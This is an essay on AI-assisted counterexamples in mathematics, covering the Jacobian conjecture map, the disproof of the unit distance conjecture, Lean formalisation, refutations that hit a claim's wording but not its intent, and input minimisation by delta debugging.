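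Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939. According to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, many people, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, claimed proofs, but each proof contained a subtle error.

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a three-dimensional counterexample on X. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* gives his affiliations as Harvard University and Anthropic, which makes the model he used. His affiliation with Anthropic hardly matters here, because readers could check the counterexample themselves.

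### The check by hand

The map sends (x, y, z) to (A, B, C), where

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The easier half is to show that it has no inverse. Three different points all go to (−1/4, 0, 0):

| Point | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
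| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points at once, which no function can do.

The other half is to show that the determinant is constant. One can work out all nine partial derivatives and multiply, but a substitution makes the calculation much shorter. Suppose first that x is not zero, and put

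u = 1 + xy and c = 2 − 3xy − x²z.

Then y = (u − 1)/x and z = (5 − 3u − c)/x². Putting these into the formula for A gives

x²A = u³(5 − 3u − c) + u(u − 1)²(3u + 1).

When this is multiplied out, the terms in u⁴ cancel, and so do the terms 5u³ and −5u³. The same substitution simplifies B and C, and the map becomes

A = (u + u² − u³c)/x², B = (2 + 4u − 3u²c)/x, C = xc.

By the chain rule, the determinant of the original map is the product of two simpler determinants. One is the determinant of the change of variables from (x, y, z) to (x, u, c). Its table of derivatives has only zeros above the diagonal, so the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries 1, x and −x², which is −x³.

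The other belongs to A, B and C as functions of x, u and c. Write p for u + u² − u³c and q for 2 + 4u − 3u²c. The partial derivatives are:

| | by x | by u | by c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2p/x³ | (1 + 2u − 3u²c)/x² | −u³/x² |
| B | −q/x² | (4 − 6uc)/x | −3u²/x |
| C | c | 0 | x |

Expanding along the bottom row leaves two contributions. The entry c contributes

(−3u²c − 2u³c + 3u⁴c²)/x³,

and the entry x contributes

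(2 + 3u²c + 2u³c − 3u⁴c²)/x³.

Everything cancels except 2/x³. Multiplying by −x³ gives −2, whatever the values of x, u and c.

This leaves the points where x = 0. The determinant is a polynomial in x, y and z, so it is continuous and must equal −2 there too. A direct calculation gives the same value. At x = 0, the bottom row of the original table of derivatives is (2, 0, 0), and the entries above the two zeros form a block with rows (8y, 1) and (1, 0), whose determinant is −1. The full determinant is therefore 2 × (−1) = −2.

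The short formulas also show that exactly three points map to (−1/4, 0, 0). If x is not zero, then xc = 0 gives c = 0, and 2 + 4u = 0 gives u = −1/2. A is then −1/(4x²), which must equal −1/4, so x is 1 or −1, with one point for each value. If x is zero, the map reduces to (z + 4y², y, 0), and only (0, 0, −1/4) has the required image.

Every step is arithmetic that another person can repeat, and a computer algebra system can do all of it. *Jacobian conjecture solution*, a post on the mathematics blog Quantum Calculus, gives Mathematica code for the check. It took expert reading to find the errors in Segre's and Gröbner's proofs, whereas multiplying out this formula would have revealed any mistake in it.

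### Checks in Isabelle and Lean

In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) repeated the check in Isabelle. They entered the three formulas as symbolic expressions and used Isabelle to verify all nine derivatives, the determinant and the shared image. They also proved that their rule for differentiating expressions agrees with the ordinary derivative of a complex function. Without that proof, a mistake in the rule could have made a false statement about the determinant look true.

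They then multiplied A by −1/2, which changes the determinant from −2 to 1 and moves the shared image to (1/8, 0, 0). The rescaled map also refutes the version of the conjecture that requires a determinant of 1. They extended the counterexample to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. For example, (x, y, z, w) goes to (A, B, C, w). This method cannot lower the dimension, and they make no claim about dimension two.

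According to Ramos and colleagues, a Lean verification appeared on the day of the announcement, which they date to 20 July. Other papers date it to 19 July, perhaps because of time zones. Ramos and colleagues also say they had AI help with the Isabelle proof. This doesn't weaken it much, since Isabelle checks every step regardless of who wrote it. A reader still has to check that the entered formulas match the announced ones and that the definitions of a constant determinant and an inverse, which take up only a few lines here, are correct.

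### Why three points collide

Tao calls the check "an extremely quick verification", but he also says that the formula looks like a massive miracle. The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree 18, and all 1,329 coefficients other than the constant must vanish. (Tao gives 1,299, apparently a slip, since his expression evaluates to 1,329.) The map's three coordinates have only 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total. He concludes that brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map.

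Other mathematicians soon worked out a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote in more elementary terms on his blog, What's new. It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The cubic

t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

is a product of three linear factors. It can therefore arise in three ways, depending on which factor is the linear polynomial and which two make up the quadratic. But if the linear polynomial shares no root with the quadratic, a small change in the cubic moves each root only a little, and one can still tell which root belongs to which polynomial. Once the scale of the two polynomials is fixed, multiplication is invertible near every such pair, even though it sends three pairs to the same cubic.

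Alpöge's map is this multiplication written in different coordinates. Tao fixes the scale of the two polynomials with one equation and requires the cubic to have coefficient 1 at s²t, which leaves three free numbers. In the notation of the hand check, the linear polynomial is xs + ut. A is the coefficient of t³ in the cubic, B is twice the coefficient of st², and C is twice the coefficient of s³. The cubic above multiplies out to s²t − t³/4, so (A, B, C) = (−1/4, 0, 0). The three colliding points correspond to its three factorisations, with linear parts t, s − t/2 and −(s + t/2).

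One remaining coincidence is that the pairs of polynomials satisfying both equations can be described by three unrestricted coordinates, as the conjecture requires. They could have formed a complicated curved space, to which the conjecture does not apply. Tao verifies by calculation that the three coordinates work, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why they do.

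### What the map taught

The mathematician Andrew Blumberg told Mashable that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing" (reported in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*). In his view, it shows only that there are a lot of polynomials, which are hard for people to check but not for machines. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, made a related complaint to Fortune (2026) that current models provide the "how" of pure mathematics without the "why".

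Blumberg is right that the formula explains very little. It contains no reference to cubics or their factors, and someone can check it all by hand without learning why the terms cancel. But Tao's count of conditions is a reason to doubt that a machine could find such a map just by trying polynomials one after another. The formula also gave mathematicians something definite to explain, and they quickly started working on an explanation.

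In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) credits Gallagher with an infinite family of further counterexamples on 20 July and Speyer with a geometric explanation on 23 July. In Speyer's account, the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao generalises the construction to every dimension above two, with maps that send arbitrarily many points, instead of three, to a typical image. Claude Fable 5 helped with his proofs and writing, though he says the main idea is his own. In September, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) gave a construction that needs little theory.

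The refutation also affects conjectures that mathematicians had shown to be equivalent to this one. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (de Bondt, 2026) derives counterexamples to one of them. It also constructs a "cubic-linear" counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture itself, meaning a map in which each coordinate is a variable plus the cube of a linear expression. This form is simpler than Alpöge's, but the map has 90 variables, so computing its 90-row determinant by hand would be tedious.

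The two-dimensional conjecture that Kraus stated is still open. *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* mentions computations that confirm it for polynomials up to degree 100. Two papers from November 2026, *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* and *Around the base ideal and the base locus of a Keller map*, describe it as unresolved.

### What the unit distance conjecture claims

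If n points in the plane are spaced 1 apart in a row, n − 1 pairs are exactly 1 apart. A square grid with the same spacing has about 2n such pairs. In 1946, Paul Erdős found that a grid with a different spacing has more.

The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, a point can therefore have 16 others at distance √65, reached by moving 1 and 8 steps or 4 and 7 steps along the two axes, in either order and in either direction along each axis. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into 1. In a large grid, nearly every point has all 16 neighbours. Each pair contains two points, so a grid of n points has about 8n pairs at distance 1.

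Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but they need larger grids. The best such number for each n gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. As n grows, the exponent falls very slowly towards 1.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for every ε > 0, there are at most n^(1+ε) pairs once n is large enough. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

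Like the weakened claim about the greedy cashier, this conjecture can't be refuted by a single example. A refutation needs a fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many sets with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The proof is far harder than the one for the coins.

### From the grid to larger number systems

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) give a shorter version of the model's proof. The proof generalises Erdős's grid, whose points are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1, so adding it to any point gives another point at unit distance. Primes such as 13 and 17 factor in the same way and give more numbers of length 1.

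Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems.

These systems have many more dimensions. Each number in them corresponds to a list of f complex numbers, or equivalently f points in the plane, and f can be as large as one likes. Alon and colleagues choose systems in which, if the first entry in a number's list has length 1, every other entry does too. The construction then takes three steps.

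First, they need many numbers of length 1. In their systems the prime 101 splits into f pairs of factors, which they can multiply in exponentially many ways. The products fall into a limited number of classes, so some class must contain many of them. Dividing products within that class leads to numbers of length 1, just as dividing 2 + i by 2 − i did.

Next, they take all the points of a suitable grid in the larger system whose f entries all have length at most R. Moving such a point by one of the numbers of length 1 moves every entry by exactly 1. Most points have many moves that stay inside this region or close to it, and counting these moves gives a lower bound on the number of pairs.

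Finally, they keep only one of the f entries. This turns every grid point into a point in the ordinary plane. Different grid points stay different, and pairs that were joined by a move are still 1 apart.

The result is at most M^f points and at least L^f/2 pairs, where M and L don't depend on f. If L is larger than M, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as the number of points raised to the power log L/log M, which is greater than 1. With M = 100 and L = 110, the exponent would be about 1.02. This exponent stays fixed as the number of points grows, whereas Erdős's falls towards 1.

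The proof must still show that suitable number systems exist for arbitrarily large f. It uses a 1960s theorem by Golod and Shafarevich, which guarantees infinitely many such systems if the number of relations in a certain group is at most a quarter of the square of the number of generators. Alon and colleagues choose an example with five generators and at most six relations, just below the limit of 25/4. That inequality is easy to check, but understanding why it is the right one takes a good deal of number theory.

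Their example gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24·10⁻³⁸. With a gain this small, n^(1+δ) doesn't reach 2n, the count for an ordinary square grid, until n has more than 10³⁶ digits. The model's own proof gives no explicit exponent. OpenAI (2026) reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine, improved the gain to δ = 0.014. Even then, n^(1+δ) exceeds 2n only when n is above about 3·10²¹. Nobody can confirm the refutation by drawing that many points and counting pairs, so anyone checking it has to follow the proof or trust somebody who has.

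### Who read the proof

Daniel Litt, one of the nine, says that two OpenAI researchers asked him to check the proof because he was familiar with the Golod–Shafarevich method, and that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Victor Wang says that checking went relatively smoothly because the complete argument fits into a few pages for readers with a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. He thinks participants might have been less willing to spend time on the details if it had been a bit longer.

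Gowers, one of the nine people named, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail, and he comments instead on what it implies about AI. The nine names therefore represent fewer than nine independent checks, and a reader outside the field is trusting that smaller group of specialists. None of them reports how many hours the work took.

The specialists also improved the proof. The model had used many primes where one is enough, so it had to balance several quantities against each other. Alon and colleagues call that part of its argument unnecessarily subtle. After reading the model's proof, Sawin suggested using a single prime. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says the original was completely valid but the human version is significantly better. Melanie Matchett Wood objects that the model's paper does not properly cite earlier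 work with closely related ideas, although the model was in some sense familiar with that work.

### A million lines of Lean

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London writes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a 2026 post on his blog Xena, that he knew many of the mathematicians who vouched for the refutation and trusted a few of them. His first question was whether anyone had formalised it in Lean, and nobody had done so in May.

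The user skybrian copied longer extracts from Buzzard's post to the discussion site Tildes. In them, Buzzard says that the company Logical Intelligence told him on 26 May, six days after the announcement, that its system had formalised the model's entire paper. He and a colleague found that it had formalised everything except the theorem from number theory, which the Lean proof assumes in order to derive the counterexample. Proving that theorem takes more than 100 pages, and a year earlier Buzzard had thought it a fantasy to formalise the theory behind it.

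On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete proof that assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. He had guided the company's model Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Lean's main mathematics library has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write.

Nobody needs to read all 1.2 million lines of the proof. If Lean accepts it, a judge only has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses. The judge could still mistake a weaker statement for the one needed, because the two may sound similar. For example, Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists another Lean proof about unit distances, based on a one-page argument by Alpöge. It avoids the advanced number theory, but according to its documentation, it does not establish a fixed gain δ, which is needed to refute Erdős's conjecture.

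The human part of such a check can be short, as in a case Buzzard describes. On 11 July a mathematician sent him a 12-page argument by Sol that answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary group of four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity. Grothendieck asked whether the corresponding fact holds for group schemes, which are more general, and Sol had found one of order 4 for which it fails. Buzzard replied that he would not read informal mathematics by an AI and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had 1,076 lines of Lean by Fable.

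He first made sure that the file contained no commands that could damage his computer. Then, in less than five minutes and without needing to understand the counterexample, he confirmed that the theorem used only concepts from Lean's standard library, that it stated that a counterexample exists, and that Lean accepted the proof.

Buzzard also received a counterexample that he had not asked for. He had got two models to write an exposition of a standard theory, and he gave it to a company, Logos, to formalise. Logos's tool reported that one claim in the text was false and supplied an explicit counterexample. Buzzard looked and agreed, although he had missed the error when he read the text. He considers a counterexample much more powerful than an objection that the tool could not quite follow the argument.

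### What the unit distance refutation taught

Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the refutation taught mathematicians anything about the problem. In his view, it showed that constructions from number theory, including very deep number theory, are far more useful in geometry than people had suspected. But it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. He expects some people in the field to be a little disappointed.

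Sawin also used the proof to explain why people had missed the construction. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to take bigger and bigger regions of one larger number system. Sawin showed that this gives the same bound as Erdős's grid whichever system one picks, so anyone who tried it would have seen no sign that changing the system helps. The gain appears only when the region stays bounded and the systems grow. Sawin tried to extend the idea to the related questions of distinct distances and unit distances in three dimensions, but found serious obstacles to both.

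The nine disagree somewhat about how hard the discovery was. Wood believes a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as the nine spent reading the model's solution. She adds that without the model's claim, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out, and he warns against declaring a finished proof obvious. Wood's view is hard to test now that everybody knows the answer, but Tsimerman's attempt at least shows that knowing the right area of mathematics was not enough to find the counterexample.

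These lessons came from reading the proof, which anyone judging it had to do anyway. Mathematicians could instead check the Jacobian map on the day it was announced, before they had begun trying to understand it.

### What is public about the searches

OpenAI says its proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. The company released an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before answering. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, reports that most of this text consists of attempts to construct a counterexample, even though most experts believed the conjecture. The model went through many ideas quickly and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. Alon and colleagues quote a passage that includes the sentence "Number fields deserve a closer look."

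They also say that the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and that people then refined the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI later measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computation. In its announcement, OpenAI does not name the model or say how many problems were in the collection and how many attempts failed. Wood points out that we can't tell from the result how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

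Alpöge disclosed much less. His post gave the formula, thanked Mathew for asking about the conjecture and thanked Fable for "working during the World Cup final". He did not include the prompts or say how many attempts the model made, whether it ran code, or how much he guided it. The post alone doesn't show whether the model started from factoring cubics or reached the formula another way. By contrast, another mathematician posted his whole ChatGPT transcript for the counterexample he announced to the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, a claim about flows in networks that had been open for about 30 years.

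## Counterexamples that defeat the wording of a claim and not its intent

A tree is a connected network with no loops, and a leaf is a point with exactly one edge. We can prove the claim that every tree has at least two leaves by following a longest path through the tree. Neither end of the path can have a second edge, because that edge would either lengthen the path or close a loop. So both ends are leaves.

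A single point with no edges refutes the claim, because it is connected and has no loops or leaves. A judge can confirm in seconds that H holds and P fails. But the proof works for every tree with at least one edge, and the author almost certainly meant those trees.

The judge must therefore make a third check, for fidelity, to see whether the refuted statement is the one its author meant. If the intended claim is true, every counterexample to the written claim must violate the condition that the author left out. But the intended claim may also be false. Suppose the claim about the greedy cashier had not required a coin of value 1. The coins 3 and 4 with the amount 6 would then refute it as written. The intended claim is also false, but showing that requires a different example, such as the coins 1, 3 and 4.

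### Two hundred conjectures from recent papers

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave language models a random sample of recent conjectures. The models produced many counterexamples that may defeat a conjecture's wording but not its intent. No expert verified the results, and the researchers warn against treating their counts as rates of newly solved problems.

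Their dataset, OpenConjecture, consists of conjectures extracted from new mathematics preprints, most of them uploaded since February 2026. The snapshot of 21 June held 3,030 conjectures that GPT-5 Mini had labelled as open. The researchers removed 769 that came from papers whose main subject was not mathematics, and GPT-5.4 ruled out another 337 as not really open. The researchers then drew 200 papers at random from those containing the remaining 1,924 conjectures and took one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate.

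Each conjecture went through up to three passes. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol received the whole paper, could search the web, and had to answer with a proof, a counterexample or the verdict "unresolved". Unresolved conjectures went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those it could not resolve went to GPT-6 Astra Pro. These two models could not search the web. They received the earlier attempts and an extract from the paper with the definitions and notation they needed.

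| Pass | Conjectures attempted | Counterexamples | Proofs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |
| Total | | 70 | 55 | 75 |

The median attempt cost about $0.97 in the first pass, $0.41 in the second and $1.71 in the third.

The researchers had each of the 125 proposed answers reviewed by a new instance of the model that had produced it. About 84% passed, including all 17 from the third pass. This is weak evidence that the answers are correct, because the two instances may share the same mathematical errors. It is even weaker evidence that the answers address the intended conjecture, because the reviewer had to test each counterexample against the conjecture's exact negation, and a single point with no edges would pass such a test. The researchers also checked the reviews for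 obvious problems, such as a reviewer rejecting a proof because of an edge case that the conjecture was probably not meant to cover.

Another review, partly prompted by Gowers's list of search methods, assessed the novelty of the counterexamples that had passed the first review. In the first two passes, about 60% were objects on a specialist's standard list of things to try, and the rest came from standard constructions. In the third pass, five of the six needed a nontrivial modification of known ingredients. That sample is small, and because the third pass used both a stronger model and conjectures that had already survived two attempts, the study can't show which of these made the difference.

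Some of the objects were very simple, such as a loop of five points, five points all joined to each other, and the trivial group, which has only one element. One model labelled a graph with a single point a "literal counterexample". Other answers had a paragraph headed "Scope", with a note that the example refuted the conjecture exactly as stated and often a list of changes to the conjecture that would exclude it. Simplicity alone doesn't make a counterexample a technicality. For example, a loop of five points is a genuine counterexample to the claim that every graph without triangles needs only two colours.

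The reviewing model therefore also judged whether the conjecture's authors might have implicitly excluded each counterexample. According to Jenne and colleagues, imprecise wording accounts for a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two passes. In one case, the model suggested that the authors had forgotten to require their geometric objects to be projective or proper, which are standard conditions in the field. In another, it suggested that two conventions did not match. These are the model's guesses, and the papers' authors could correct them.

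The models gave these answers even though they were instructed to interpret each conjecture as its authors intended. Incomplete extracts may explain some of the failures in the second pass. The researchers found it hard to collect every assumption behind a conjecture, because a paper may state an assumption only in the introduction or not at all, and a language model often judged the extracts incomplete. But in the first pass the model had the full paper and still produced most of the counterexamples.

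Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that a later preprint had already settled, and only three of those nine included an independent argument. The study also used models from only one company and didn't repeat the runs, so its figures may not apply to other models.

### What Erdős meant

In an earlier study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's website of Erdős problems listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia's verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Human graders set 12 aside as ambiguous and found fundamental errors in 137 of the other 200. They judged the remaining 63 technically correct, but found that only 13 addressed the problem Erdős had intended.

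These 63 answers include proofs and references to published solutions, so the figures don't give a rate for counterexamples alone. But they show that a mathematically correct answer can easily address a different problem from the one intended. The most common cause was that Aletheia didn't have the definitions from Bloom's site, so it used another valid meaning of a technical term. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left something out. Feng and colleagues report that the longest and hardest step was checking whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem.

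One version of Erdős problem 918 has a short refutation on a technicality. It asks for a graph with ℵ₂ points that needs ℵ₂ colours, while every subgraph with ℵ₁ points needs ℵ₀ colours. (ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite sizes.) No such graph exists, because taking ℵ₁ of the points and none of the edges gives a subgraph that needs only one colour.

The intended question asks for subgraphs that need *at most* ℵ₀ colours, so a subgraph that needs only one colour is not an objection. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, traces the confusion to two papers. Erdős and Hajnal wrote "at most" in 1968, but Erdős omitted it in 1969. The 1968 paper also considers only induced subgraphs, which keep every edge between the chosen points. Google DeepMind's proof-search system AlphaProof found that the version without "at most" also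 has a trivial solution for induced subgraphs.

Sometimes the wording allows several reasonable readings with different answers. The answer to part of Erdős problem 741 depends on what "density" means. The density of a set of whole numbers is the share of the first N numbers that belong to it, in the limit as N grows. This limit may not exist. For example, numbers beginning with 1 make up about 1/9 of the numbers below 1,000 but about 5/9 of those below 2,000, and their share keeps rising and falling between these values. This set has an upper density of 5/9 and a lower density of 1/9. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an AI agent disproved the problem's claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version for lower density is still open. Bloom's website marks the problem as solved.

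A trivial solution is a sign to the judge that something is wrong, but Problem 75 was non-trivial even as misstated, and Aletheia solved it correctly. The website had also copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Feng and colleagues learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, though he had stated it properly in two others.

According to Alon and colleagues, Erdős made clear that either a proof or a disproof of the upper bound in the unit distance conjecture would qualify for his $500 prize, so a counterexample answers the problem as he intended it.

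### Lean statements that don't say what people meant

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but the statement may be a bad translation of the original problem. Contributors to the *Formal Conjectures* collection have corrected 291 misstated problems. Of these, 252 (87%) were errors in translation, 23 came from unstated conventions in the source, and 16 came from errors in the source.

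An unstated convention caused an error in the first Lean version of a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list. Let A and B be two sets of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some member of A and some member of B must add up to a composite number, one that is a product of two smaller numbers. The first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. For N = 1, A and B can both be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the statement is false. Green meant the question for sufficiently large N, and the corrected version includes that condition.

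A translation can also exclude every object it was meant to describe. One definition in the collection was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x + 1. But in Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above the highest power that appears are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any claim about all such polynomials was then true because there were none, and Lean would have rejected even a genuine counterexample to the intended claim. The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the degree to be odd.

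Mathematicians can also miss the point of a conjecture by stating it in a form that is too easy to prove. Vaught's conjecture says, roughly, that the number of countable structures satisfying a given list of axioms is either countable or as large as the number of real numbers. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, rejected one formal version because it follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis, the assumption that no size lies between countable infinity and the number of real numbers.

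Errors remain even after expert review. *Formal Conjectures* audited 100 statements it had used to test AI systems and found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems and at least as hard as intended. Four were impossible to prove as stated, and three were weaker than intended.

AI systems are good at finding such errors because they try the easy cases. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove statements in the collection, and people who inspect its results mostly find misstated problems. John Baez reports that another system, Harmonic's Aristotle, found a trivial proof of Erdős problem 480 by exploiting an error in the problem's formal version. If a system quickly refutes a Lean version of a well-known open conjecture, a judge should first suspect an error in the translation.

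### Tests that are wrong

A claim that a program is correct can seem false because the test is wrong, in which case the supposed counterexample refutes neither the claim's wording nor its intent. *CodeContests+* (2025), which describes a dataset of programming problems with generated tests, gives an example from the 2007 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. The problem setter made an error that left Problem J with an incorrect test case. A judge who trusts such a test can reject a correct program.

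Validators are supposed to prevent this, but they can be too strict or too lenient. For *CodeContests+*, a language model writes a validator from each problem statement. The researchers run it on the sample inputs in the statement, and if it rejects any, it is too strict. They have no automatic way to detect a validator that is too lenient, so a few invalid inputs can still get through.

The output checker can also be too lenient, and Shi and colleagues look for wrong outputs that it would accept. For example, if the cashier has to list the coins in increasing order, a checker that sorts the list before comparing it would accept "4 3" and miss a real counterexample.

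Reference solutions can be wrong too, as Sinha and colleagues found when models wrote their own. A judge can compare several independent solutions to catch such errors, but those solutions may share a mistake.

Intent is easier to settle for contest programs than for conjectures, because the problem statement lists the limits on the input. A contestant can't object that an extreme input within those limits was never meant to count.

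### When a literal refutation is useful

One reply is that a literal refutation still helps because it shows that the claim must be restated. This is most convincing when the missing condition is not obvious. Erdős problem 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k with whole-number coefficients. It originally asked whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n, meaning that no whole number above 1, raised to the power k − 2, divides f(n). For k = 5, consider

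f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8.

The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 120, so f(n) is a multiple of 8, which is 2³, and is never cube-free. This polynomial doesn't factor, so the claim would still fail if it excluded products of simpler polynomials.

Attempts to formalise the problem led to a better statement on the website. It now requires, among other things, that for every prime p there is some n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n). The example above violates this condition for p = 2. A number theorist might have assumed the condition, but anyone who used the original wording could have made a mistake.

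Problem 728 shows how a restatement can lead to a real result. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!. Both a and b must exceed a given fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n. As written, the problem has the trivial solution a = b = n. Both expressions then equal n!n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than any fixed multiple of log n for large enough n.

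The corrected version also caps a + b − n at a larger multiple of log n, which rules out this solution for large n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle in January 2026, when it was still unclear which version Erdős had meant. The problem is now considered fully resolved.

A literal refutation also exposes a real error, whatever the author intended, if somebody will use the claim exactly as written. A later proof may apply the claim about leaves to a tree that shrinks to one vertex, and a program may receive an empty list that its author never considered.

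The refutation is much less useful if the missing condition is on the next page of the paper, or if somebody dropped it when copying the claim, because it then exposes a fault in the copy and the author learns nothing. It can also create a false impression of progress. In November 2025, Aristotle proved a version of Erdős problem 124. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat site, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom pointed out that Erdős had posed two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Bloom added that the solution seemed to have no bearing on the harder version, which was the one in the original paper. He thought Erdős might have miswritten the easier version, but called this pure speculation.

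The opposite risk is that an author who dislikes a counterexample will claim to have excluded it all along. Lakatos's pupils argue about this when one of them keeps redefining "polyhedron" to exclude awkward examples. A judge can look for evidence that the condition predates the counterexample. The 1968 paper provides this evidence for problem 918, and the proof provides it for the claim about leaves, because the proof requires a path with two ends.

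Writing the formal statement in advance avoids much of this dispute. *Formal Conjectures* already contained a Lean version of the Jacobian conjecture when Alpöge announced his counterexample, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit it. A formal proof confirmed that the counterexample refutes that version.

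## Reducing a counterexample to what a person can check by hand

A judge has to read a counterexample to decide whether it fits the author's intent, and a long input may first need to be minimised. To do this, a person or a program repeatedly removes part of the input and reruns the test, keeping the change if the test still fails and undoing it otherwise.

People used to simplify failure-inducing inputs by hand. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) reports that in July 1999 the engineers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 bug reports waiting to be simplified. The engineers asked for volunteers and promised a signed T-shirt to anyone who simplified 20.

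### Five coins and the amount 31

With coins of 1, 3, 4, 10 and 25, the greedy cashier pays 31 as 25 + 4 + 1 + 1. Three coins would be enough, 25 + 3 + 3, so the greedy method doesn't always use the fewest coins.

The counterexample needs the 25 coin. Without it, the cashier pays with four coins (10, 10, 10 and 1), and no payment uses fewer, because three coins of at most 10 make at most 30.

Lowering the amount to 6 first works better. The cashier pays 4 + 1 + 1 where 3 + 3 would do, and the 25 and the 10 are now too large to use, so both can be removed. The coins 1, 3 and 4 have to stay. Without the 3 or the 4, the greedy method is optimal for the amount 6, and without the 1 the input is invalid.

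A reducer could try removing the 25 again later, but that helps only if it has lowered the amount by then. Suppose it lowers the amount by one at a time. At 30 the cashier pays 25 + 4 + 1, which is optimal, so the amount stays at 31. The reducer can remove the 10, but then it is stuck with the coins 1, 3, 4 and 25. A reducer that first halves the amount, rounding up, gets to 16, where the cashier also fails. It can then remove the 25 but not the 10, because the cashier would pay 16 optimally without the 10. Halving again gives 8, which the cashier also pays optimally, so the amount stays at 16. Both reducers stop at a valid counterexample that isn't the smallest one.

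### Delta debugging

Finding the smallest failing part of an input can require testing every subset of its elements, and n elements have 2ⁿ subsets. Hildebrandt and Zeller settle for a 1-minimal input, which fails but no longer produces the failure if any single element is removed. Their algorithm, ddmin, is the basic form of delta debugging and works as follows.

1. Split the input into two parts.
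2. Test each part alone. If one fails, keep only that part and return to step 1.
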